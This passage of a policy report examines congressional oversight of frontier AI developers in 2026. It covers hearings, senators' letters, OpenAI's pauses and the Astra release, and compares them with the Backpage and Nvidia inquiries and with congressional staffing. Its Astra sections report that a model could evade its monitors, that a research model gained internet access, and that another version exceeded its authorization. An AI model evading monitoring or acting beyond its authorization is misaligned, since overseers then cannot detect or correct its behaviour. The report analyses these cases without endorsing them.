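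### The June hearing and the executive order

The House cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on 4 June, five days before that release and 58 days after the Mythos announcement. Its chair, Andy Ogles, said that the most advanced of the new models "was judged too dangerous to release publicly" and had gone to about 50 large companies instead (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He did not name the company that made this judgement or ask whether Congress should leave such judgements to companies.

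Nobody from Anthropic or OpenAI testified. The hearing transcript, published in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), lists witnesses from Google, the security start-up Corridor, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include both Anthropic and OpenAI. It is not publicly known whether the subcommittee invited either company. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was in Washington that week to argue against requiring government approval of new models.

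At the hearing, Jack Cable, Corridor's chief executive, said that only 6% of the 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had disclosed through Mythos had a fix. Wider access to a model with similar skills would therefore help attackers as well as defenders, unless the safeguards worked. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, said the models' hacking abilities matched forecasts from more than a year earlier and should not have surprised anyone.

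President Trump had signed his executive order on voluntary early access two days before the hearing. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, which described weeks of conflict inside the White House over how far to regulate. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* noted that industry representatives argued a longer review would slow product releases. The final order made the review voluntary and cut it to at most 30 days.

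The order required agencies to design, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. Developers could ask the government whether a model was capable enough to qualify for early review, and could work with officials to choose which partners would get the model first. The text in the Federal Register gives Congress no role in these steps and does not require agencies to tell committees which models they have tested. Ogles supported the order and promised to watch the work of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency with a role under the order. Such oversight is proper, but it concerned the agency's conduct more than the companies'.

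Congress was also a bystander eight days later, when the Commerce Department's export-control letter led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 3 August, more than a month after Commerce had lifted the restrictions, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand questioned the administration in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). They complained that Commerce and Anthropic had negotiated out of public view. They also asked what standards and legal powers the administration was using, and whether officials had informally demanded changes to models under threat of export controls. They wrote that officials using powers delegated by Congress had to keep it "fully apprised".

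Anthropic has since voluntarily kept Mythos restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that versions 5.1 and 5.2 also went only to vetted organisations.

### OpenAI's pauses in August

OpenAI interrupted its work several times before releasing Astra. The first time was immediately after the Hugging Face breach in July, when it stopped frontier models from running in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then restored the work in stages under tighter controls.

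On 7 August OpenAI announced that recent internal tests and expert assessments meant it could no longer rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

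On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the breach and the Astra results, and said rapid progress in its own research had made stronger safeguards more urgent. Neither August announcement mentions Congress.

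OpenAI's account to reporters was slightly different. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" but said the incident had shown how urgent they were. These statements are compatible if the Astra results would have forced the changes anyway. They also made OpenAI look more careful than if it had paused only because of the breach.

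The dates suggest that Congress had little influence on the August pauses. OpenAI described its two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August, so the pause had probably begun by the 4th. The only congressional letter to OpenAI about the breach known to have been sent before then was the Homeland Security subcommittee's request for a briefing. On 10 August, Greg Casar and his colleagues sent their questions, and Senator Bernie Sanders asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause the development of new systems, as Gizmodo reported. OpenAI had announced its first restrictions on Astra by then. Anthropic continued to insist that its safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

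### Why OpenAI released a model that was harder to monitor

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company had concluded Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, while Casar's follow-up questions were still unanswered. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got Astra first and paying customers were to follow within days, but only a small group of trusted testers got its most powerful hacking abilities.

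OpenAI itself disclosed the main objection to the release. *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how reliably overseers can detect misbehaviour, largely by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, and said it took the trend seriously.

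OpenAI argued that it could release Astra anyway because the model was less likely to misbehave. The worrying results came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every external use in which Astra operated software tools, which required significant computing power.

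This argument is reasonable, since a well-behaved model that is harder to monitor could be safer than a badly behaved one that is easier to monitor. But the evidence of good behaviour came partly from monitoring, which is less reliable when a model is harder to monitor. OpenAI seemed to recognise this problem, and said the results showed the importance of auditing methods that do not depend on a model's written reasoning.

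Senator Richard Blumenthal raised the objection in a 9 September letter to Altman, published by the senator's office, which asked why OpenAI had deployed a model weeks after the breach "knowing that it was more capable of evading accountability". He also asked how OpenAI had assessed whether changes to Astra's design would affect oversight and records of what its agents did. He accused the company of appearing to put performance and profit first. OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly.

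The safety overview, published six days before his letter, is the closest thing to an answer. It explains why OpenAI thought Astra was safer than Sol overall, but not who approved the release or how far monitorability would have had to fall for OpenAI to withhold the model. An executive under oath could have answered both questions without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, went further the next day. TMTPost's Chinese-language report *美国参议员致信OpenAI* says he asked which risk standard OpenAI had applied to Astra and whether government agencies had evaluated it. He wrote that OpenAI should immediately stop offering Astra to the public if the company could not show that it could monitor the model adequately. He asked for a reply by 17 September. There is no sign that OpenAI withdrew Astra.

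### The September pause and GPT-6.1

OpenAI stopped work again on 20 September. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training resumed without any live internet connection.

During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The next day, Van Hollen's office noted in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that the decision had followed his letter.

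Van Hollen's letter came 18 days before OpenAI held back a version of GPT-6 Astra, but the letter was probably not the main cause. He had asked OpenAI to reconsider the model because it was hard to monitor. OpenAI held back a different version because it exceeded its instructions, and left the version he had complained about on the market. A failed internal test explains both decisions better than his letter does.

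Events in Washington may still have affected how OpenAI treated a borderline result. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests that the model failed narrowly. OpenAI announced its decision one day before AI executives met President Trump to sign safety commitments and two days before Josh Hawley's hearing on rogue agents. Releasing a model that had just fallen short on staying within its authorisation would have been embarrassing that week. No committee is publicly known to have asked for the test results or the date managers first saw them, which would show how much the politics mattered.

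### How much the other pressures counted

OpenAI's own findings are the best-supported explanation for its actions. They match the work it stopped in each case, and the first pauses came before most of the letters. Employees' influence is harder to trace. Staff ran the tests and interpreted the results, so the findings partly reflect their judgement, but there is little public evidence of how they argued over Astra's release.

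In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the White House asked it to (SiliconANGLE, *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting*, 2026). The company objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (Gizmodo, *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*). Two weeks earlier, the government had used export controls against Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. In August, OpenAI promised to have government agencies test Astra, but nothing public suggests that the White House asked it to delay the model.

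Commercial pressure probably favoured releasing Astra quickly. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described a company trying to regain the initiative. Willison (2026) noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Astra level with Sol on its general index and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI also said its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work used.

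But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another incident like the one involving Hugging Face could have badly damaged that plan. Investors would have had reason to favour some caution even if no member of Congress had written a letter.

### Letters, deadlines and release dates

Members of Congress can write a letter quickly, and the deadlines they set in August and September were no longer than the typical gap between one company's major releases.

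| Interval in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|
| Van Hollen's letter to its deadline | 7 |
| Casar's first letter to its deadline | 14 |
| Blumenthal's letter to its deadline | 15 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to Gemini 4 Neon | 21 |
| Hawley's letter to its deadline | 22 |
| GPT-6 Astra's release to the decision against GPT-6.1 | 25 |
| OpenAI's first warning about Astra to its release | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra's release to Hawley's hearing | 27 |

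Only Hawley wrote as chair of a subcommittee conducting an investigation. By the time he held his hearing, OpenAI had released one version of Astra and rejected the next.

Congress looks even less able to keep pace when the whole industry is counted. A committee that opened an inquiry after each release would never catch up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month. Google followed on 18 November with Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

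But a committee did have time to ask about Astra before its release, because OpenAI warned of the model's hacking ability 27 days ahead. If a chair had written on 10 August, the day of Casar's letter, and given OpenAI two weeks to send all of Astra's safety results, even a reply as late as the one to Casar would have arrived on 31 August, three days before the release. The request would have had to be broad to cover the decline in monitorability, which OpenAI did not announce until release day. Congress is also normally in recess in August, and the members writing to OpenAI were concentrating on the breach.

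An answer on 31 August would have let members object while OpenAI could still easily change its plans. A longer reply period makes an answer more thorough but also more likely to arrive after the release.

### The case for private briefings

AI companies and some committee leaders argue that Congress learns more, and sooner, from voluntary briefings than from adversarial hearings. They can cite Mythos, since Homeland Security Committee staff heard from Anthropic six weeks before the public hearing. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chair, told Axios that such meetings help the committee identify risks and make sure "Congress is asking the right questions." He was also holding private roundtables with technology executives.

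Secrecy is useful when the subject is hacking. Anthropic withheld the details of many flaws Mythos had found until software makers could fix them, and by Cable's figures very few had a fix by June. A company can discuss such flaws in a classified room, but an executive questioned about them in public would have to refuse to answer or risk helping attackers. In private, engineers can also spend an hour explaining a test to staff, far longer than a member gets at a hearing, with less fear that what they say will be used in a hostile letter.

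Meserole made a related argument at the June hearing. He wanted the government to build on the channels companies already use to share information with agencies and each other, and to give companies clearer guidance on antitrust law and export controls. Companies that fear breaking those laws may not share useful warnings.

Private sessions can change lawmakers' minds. Around the time of the April briefings, members of the Homeland Security Committee saw a demonstration of models manipulated to ignore their safeguards, including how someone might use them to plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" afterward, and Ogles said Congress was "light years behind" the technology.

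The case is strongest for technical education and weakest for decisions about releases, because the company chooses what to show. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI told any committee about Astra's reduced monitorability before 3 September, and nobody in Congress raised the matter publicly until after the release. If OpenAI told no committee, its dozens of meetings with members left out one of the most important facts about its newest model.

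Timing is the easier problem to fix. Anthropic let its partners work with Mythos in confidence for several weeks before announcing the model, so it could have given cleared committee staff a classified briefing during that time.

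## Three inquiries in which Congress compelled answers from companies

One congressional committee has subpoenaed OpenAI about foreign speech rules, but none is publicly known to have subpoenaed a frontier developer about the safety of a model. Other committees have made reluctant companies in other industries answer. A Senate subcommittee took 15 months to obtain the website Backpage's records and report on them. Nvidia's chief executive agreed to questioning within days, after House Republicans threatened a subpoena.

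### Backpage, 2015 to 2017

Backpage earned much of its money from classified adverts for sex, some of which offered trafficked children. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wanted to know how the company screened these adverts. The subcommittee's chair, the Ohio Republican Rob Portman, and its ranking member, the Missouri Democrat Claire McCaskill, asked for voluntary cooperation in the spring of 2015 and subpoenaed the company in July. Backpage refused to comply. On 1 October the senators replaced the subpoena with a narrower one addressed to the chief executive, Carl Ferrer.

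Ferrer handed over a few documents and objected to the rest of the demand, mainly on First Amendment grounds. Portman and McCaskill then took the dispute through every stage of the Senate's civil procedure.

| Date | Event | Months after the subpoena to Ferrer |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2015 | Ferrer fails to appear at a hearing | 1½ |
| February 2016 | The parent committee votes 15–0 to enforce the subpoena | 4 |
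| 17 March 2016 | The full Senate votes 96–0 to sue | 5½ |
| 5 August 2016 | A federal district judge orders Ferrer to comply | 10 |
| 13 September 2016 | The Supreme Court declines to delay the order | 11½ |
| 10 January 2017 | The subcommittee holds its final hearing, having just published its report | 15 |

The Senate had not approved a civil contempt case since 1995, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman, McCaskill Win Bipartisan Committee Vote to Hold ‘Backpage’ Website Accountable*. Both parties backed the case against Backpage throughout. The Senate set aside one hour to debate the resolution (Congressional Record, 2016).

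The court order produced more than a million pages. They showed that Backpage had automatically deleted words suggesting that the person in an advert was a child and then published the rest of the advert, a practice it would never have disclosed voluntarily. When the report came out, the company closed its adult section in the United States and complained of government censorship, but many of the adverts moved to its dating pages.

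That closure resembles a changed deployment decision more than anything Congress has obtained from a frontier developer. But Backpage also faced criminal enforcement. California had charged Ferrer in October 2016, and in April 2018 the FBI seized the site and Ferrer pleaded guilty. That same month, 30 months after the subpoena to Ferrer, President Trump signed a law that made it easier to sue and prosecute websites that facilitate sex trafficking.

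Few companies hold out as Ferrer did. Lawyers at Covington argued in *The Senate's District Court Win in the Backpage Subpoena Fight* (Inside Political Law, 2016) that courts rarely rule on congressional subpoenas because most companies can't endure the publicity of a contempt proceeding. Backpage had little reputation left to protect. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public and has far more to lose, so it would probably settle sooner. If it did fight, 15 months would be a long time in this industry. A 15-month dispute that began the day Anthropic announced Mythos would end in July 2027.

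The case is also less useful as a precedent than it first looked. An appeals court vacated the ruling in 2017 because the inquiry was over and the dispute was moot. Inside Political Law had expected the ruling to contribute significantly to the law on congressional investigations.

### House Judiciary and the technology companies, 2025 and 2026

On 13 March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation to find out whether officials had pressed AI companies to censor speech. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* reported that the requests covered five years.

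These letters appear to have been voluntary requests, although Engadget and others called them subpoenas. The House Judiciary Committee's index, *Letters*, describes them as letters "for information" and uses "subpoena" for separate demands the committee sent two weeks earlier, some to the same companies. The committee's announcement, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, also refers only to letters. What the 16 companies sent back is not publicly known.

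On 25 February 2025, Jordan subpoenaed eight companies for their communications with foreign officials about censorship laws, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025). OpenAI was not one of the eight, but it was under a similar subpoena by March 2026. By then the companies had produced "thousands of internal documents", according to the committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

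This is weaker evidence of Congress's power than the number of documents suggests, because the companies may have welcomed the subpoenas. Some had complained publicly about foreign regulators, and the committee said companies needed the subpoenas to disclose documents without foreign interference. A subpoenaed company can tell a European official that it had no choice. It would have no such reason to welcome a subpoena for evidence of its own safety failures.

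Jordan told the companies that the demands in his subpoenas were "continuing in nature", so they had to keep preserving and producing new communications. A committee investigating AI could draft a demand for safety test results the same way and receive them for each new model without issuing a new subpoena. A developer might dispute how far a subpoena can cover documents that do not yet exist, and in the House the demand would still expire when that Congress ends.

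Jordan can also move quickly. The committee's index shows that he and two colleagues wrote to eight health insurers about fraud on 15 December 2025 and again about subpoenas on 9 February, 56 days later. At that pace, Josh Hawley's September letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach would have led to a subpoena in early November, although Hawley would have needed another senator's agreement.

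But a chair who can compel answers from AI companies also decides what to ask them. The index's list for the current Congress covers January 2025 to late July 2026, and none of its titles refers to the safety of an AI model. This is partly because the committee's jurisdiction centres on courts, civil liberties and competition, but it also reflects Jordan's priorities. He used compulsion to get OpenAI's correspondence with foreign regulators in the same period that Anthropic judged a model too dangerous for general release.

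### Nvidia, November and December 2026

Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier developers use to train their models, and American law restricts sales of its best chips to China. Authorities have investigated one of its customers, the Singapore computing firm Megaspeed, over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 it emerged that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang has said he did not believe this, and in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) he told the Senate that he never gave her confidential information.

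Huang had resigned by mid-November, when Republicans in both chambers were trying to arrange his testimony, according to CBS News' *GOP lawmakers push Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to appear before Congress* (2026). Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, asked Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify publicly, ABC News' *House and Senate Republicans call on Howard Lutnick, Jensen Huang to testify* (2026) reported.

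In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026), three House chairs announced on 17 November that Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had "voluntarily agreed" to transcribed interviews. CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify as Congress raises concerns* (2026) reported that Huang agreed after Republicans threatened to subpoena him. Both descriptions can be true, because a witness who expects a subpoena gains some goodwill, and perhaps some control over the terms, by agreeing first.

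Huang's interview on 1 December lasted more than 11 hours. The chairs and ranking members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and select committee on China questioned him in private and under oath. He often said that he did not know or could not remember, and the two chairs counted 138 uses of "I do not recall", according to Bower's *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* (2026). Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chair, said that Huang had shown "willful blindness" to the security risks, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026).

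The next day they questioned Teter for nine hours. Mast told reporters that Teter's account "absolutely" contradicted Huang's, though he believed Teter had not known about the relationship (Paoletto 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). Because the committees interviewed two insiders separately about the same events, they could check each account against the other. Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI had no comparable pair of interviews, at least in public.

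The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang on 3 December, in public and under oath. Early in the hearing, he admitted to Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He believed the smuggling happened after Nvidia sold its chips to computer manufacturers. When Senator Andy Kim asked about firms that rent computing power to others, Huang said their users were not his customers and that identifying them was a real problem.

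Scott announced that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, however tangential (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, wanted to subpoena the board. The committee had already authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, six days after he agreed to the interviews and eight days before the first one. It said it had received input from "senior levels" of the US government. Huang told the Senate that President Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board. Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's ranking member, called the reinstatement reckless, and several Republicans also objected.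 They could not prevent it, because Congress has no say in who runs a private company.

### Why export-control law made Huang's answers matter

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, someone who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department can also fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale or bar it from exporting. Much depends on what the seller knew. The department's rules forbid a company to supply a controlled chip if it knows the buyer is about to divert it illegally, and a company that deliberately avoids learning the facts is treated as knowing them.

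In a carefully worded written statement, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending, or would send, them to China. Mast's accusation of wilful blindness, whether or not he meant the term in its legal sense, describes what a prosecutor might try to prove. Any answer about Megaspeed could therefore become evidence of what Nvidia knew and whether it had chosen not to find out.

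An OpenAI executive could have given equally frank answers about GPT-6 Astra without admitting to any comparable offence. No federal statute sets a standard for how easy a model must be to monitor, so OpenAI could report that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and release it the same day. Testimony could still hurt the company if it contradicted what OpenAI had told investors or the public, and a plaintiff might use it in a negligence case over later harm, but neither risk makes the release itself unlawful.

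Export law is a useful but imperfect comparison, because its enforcement depends on officials who answer to the President. On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Lutnick, whose department enforces the rules, was a subject of the inquiry. The law also may not cover everything senators object to. Scott complained that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which does not require exporting chips to China.

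When the House chairs released Huang's transcript on 4 December, they also said Congress had to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

Huang told senators that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, formed a board committee on national security and export controls, and developed technology to help locate its chips. He conceded that not every customer or country would accept the tracking technology. Congress may have hastened some of these changes, but Nvidia also had reason to calm investors and avoid possible penalties.

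### Do committees lack will or power?

These inquiries show that committees can get information from companies. Portman and McCaskill beat a company that fought them to the Supreme Court. House Republicans got one of the world's best-known executives to answer questions under oath for a whole day, even though a President of their own party supported him. But when Sam Altman declined to testify about the Hugging Face breach, the hearing went ahead without him, and no subpoena is known to have followed. The most likely explanation is that too few of the senators with a say over subpoenas wanted one badly enough.

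Congress's will to compel answers depends on political circumstances as well as character. Scott said that members of both parties had been raising concerns about chip smuggling for several months, yet Huang faced questions under oath only after the news about his private life. Backpage involved the sale of children for sex, and no senator voted to protect it. The Hugging Face breach was serious, but the victim was a company few voters had heard of, and some Republicans worried that slowing OpenAI would help China. A committee that acts mainly when there is a scandal will tend to act after the decision it might have questioned has already been made.

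A chair also has legitimate reasons to hold back. Morrison Foerster advises companies to assume that anything they give Congress will become public, since committees control their own records and can release them. The House chairs published Huang's private testimony three days after he gave it. That did little damage, but publishing OpenAI's logs could help attackers. A chair might reasonably accept a confidential briefing instead, though a narrow subpoena with agreed protections would be better.

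Defenders of the status quo and supporters of a regulator can both reply that more subpoenas would not have changed any release. A committee that had obtained every Astra test result in August would still have had to persuade OpenAI to wait. Congress also lacked the power to punish in the Nvidia and Backpage cases. Nvidia's board restored Huang while both chambers were investigating him. Backpage closed its adult section, but it was facing prosecutors as well as senators.

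That reply is right about any single release but less convincing over a longer period. The Backpage documents helped produce a statute 15 months after the report, and the senators could not have made the same case for it from the company's public statements alone. Records from a frontier developer might similarly help pass a bill on licensing or incident reporting, or members might conclude from them that no bill is needed. Congress does not have those records because it has lacked the will to get them, but even the most determined committee chair could not stop a release without a new law.

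### Plans for 2027

Democrats will hold at least 54 Senate seats and more than 250 House seats, according to Morrison Foerster's count two days after the election. Robert Garcia of California, who is due to chair the House Oversight Committee, responded to the result, "Lawyer up." Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wrote "Subpoenas."

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) sorts the new majority's stated plans into ten categories, including AI companies, data centres, surveillance, and the White House's ties to the industry. Nvidia dominated the announcements in late November. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and of Lutnick's Commerce Department. Kim wanted Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to testify under oath.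 Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted to know who had traded Nvidia's shares before the company announced Huang's return.

The Nvidia inquiry should continue after the majority changes. Gregory Meeks of New York, the ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, helped question Huang and is in line to chair the committee. Warren said at the December hearing that she would fight in the new Congress to rein in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence". That could lead to questions about model releases, but much of the agenda concerns the Trump administration's conduct, so AI safety will have to compete for hearing time.

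Morrison Foerster expects committees across Congress to call in AI leaders. It lists House Energy and Commerce and the Senate's Banking, Commerce, and Energy and Natural Resources committees as the main ones for AI and data centres. Trump's message on election night was "VETO", and the firm thinks comprehensive AI legislation is unlikely, which is one reason it expects so many hearings.

Even without a new law, the firm expects committee reports to guide state attorneys general and perhaps private plaintiffs. A state could therefore act on documents that a congressional committee had obtained but could not use to punish anyone. Democrats won the office of attorney general in Texas, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas.

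The firm's doubts about enforcement matter most in the House. If a House committee subpoenaed a developer in February 2027 and the dispute lasted as long as the one with Backpage, it would end in May 2028, about seven months before the subpoena expired. That leaves little time for a slow vote or a second appeal. A House committee would also lack the statutory right to sue that Portman and McCaskill relied on.

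## Staff, expertise and divided jurisdiction in Congress

The House committees that Democrats will take over in January 2027 employ about half as many people as they did in 1992, judging by 2023 figures. Committee staff draft letters, interview witnesses and read what companies hand over, and few of them are likely to have worked on AI. The shortage probably weakened and delayed Congress's questions to frontier developers, but it does less to explain why committees accepted incomplete answers.

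### Committee staff since the 1970s

The House publishes no authoritative count of its staff, so *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) relies mostly on House telephone directories. House committees had 1,891 staff in 1977, 2,233 in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023. Most of the fall came after Republicans won control, when the number dropped from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995. Total House staff still grew slightly between 1977 and 2023, mainly among the officers who run services such as computing and security. Petersen suggests that the House may have moved away from collective work, including investigations, towards members' individual work for constituents.

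Senate committees had no lasting decline of that size. *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) lists 1,084 committee staff in 1977, 1,307 in 1980 and 1,194 in 2022. R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress* puts the fall in committee staff since 1994 at 33%, but the directories suggest about 22% for the two chambers together and 40% for the House alone.

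Congressional pay makes it hard to recruit people who understand frontier models. Members of Congress have earned $174,000 a year since 2009, and House rules cap senior staff pay at somewhat more than $200,000. An experienced researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times that, including shares. Staff also leave often. LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional employees, found that House staff turnover in 2021 was the highest in at least 20 years.

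No official count of congressional staff with technical training seems to exist. About a decade ago, Travis Moore, who founded the TechCongress fellowship, could find only seven people with formal technical training among roughly 3,500 legislative staff. His informal count is out of date, but the problem persists. At a House hearing on how Congress should respond to the end of judicial deference to agencies, conservative and liberal experts all called for more staff, Saksa reported in Roll Call.

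### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress used to employ its own technology experts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of new technologies. Members had complained that they depended on the executive branch for expert advice about its own proposals. Representative Chuck Mosher said Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned", and it is in a fairly similar position with AI companies today.

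According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office produced about 750 assessments and other papers. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995 (about $33 million in 2019 prices). The law capped its staff at 143 from 1985, and higher counts from the early 1990s probably include contractors. Its board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties.

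The Congress elected in 1994 had promised to cut legislative staff. Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment also said that it worked too slowly, showed bias in some reports and duplicated the work of other bodies. The House voted to give the office's functions and $15 million to the Congressional Research Service, and a Senate attempt to save the office failed 54 to 45, as COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported. Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to abolish it, and it closed on 29 September 1995.

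The complaint about speed would matter even more for AI. The 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about GPT-6 Astra and the model's release were too few for a full assessment. But an office with experts already on staff could have used that time to tell a committee which test results to ask for.

Congress never repealed the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, so it could revive the Office of Technology Assessment by funding it. The House tried to do so in 2019 with $6 million, but the final spending act left the money out. The 1972 act lets the office's board issue subpoenas by majority vote, so the board of a revived office could subpoena an AI developer if at least one member crossed party lines. The office could not test a model itself, because the act forbids it to run laboratories or test facilities, but it could hire an independent evaluator.

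### What replaced it

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, took over some of this work. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. The team gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025).

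GAO's broader workforce is shrinking. Gene Dodaro, then its head, warned in a letter covered by MeriTalk that a 2025 House proposal would force it to cut at least 2,200 jobs and reverse its build-up of scientific expertise. Congress kept the budget flat instead. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Williams Brown, 2026) shows that, because costs are rising, even the increase GAO has requested for 2027 would pay for only 3,210 staff, down from 3,556 in 2025. The same testimony lists assessments of generative AI's commercial development, its training data and its environmental and human effects.

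Such assessments are useful background for a bill, but they cannot establish why OpenAI resumed testing in July or who approved Astra. GAO's legal right to records mainly covers federal agencies and recipients of federal money. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and explains the law, but it does not investigate companies. It had 543 employees in 2019, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

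Committees and members also borrow experts through fellowships, and outside donors often pay their salaries. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said these fellows might steer Congress towards catastrophic risks and licensing, and away from harms such as discrimination. Two months later, Politico reported that companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were helping to fund a different group of AI fellows in Senate offices.

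Donors can influence the advice Congress gets from sponsored fellows without instructing them, by favouring programmes whose applicants already share the donors' concerns. But an office that refuses every sponsored fellow may have nobody who can understand a safety report. Disclosing who pays each fellow would help members judge the advice. Permanent staff on public salaries would be better, and Congress could afford them. Adjusted for inflation, the Office of Technology Assessment's last full budget was smaller than the amount AI companies and their executives and investors put into the 2026 elections.

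### Which committees deal with AI

The rules of each chamber divide subjects among committees, and AI is relevant to most of them. The table uses the directory counts for 2023 in the House and 2022 in the Senate. Each figure includes both parties' staff and covers all of the committee's work, not just AI.

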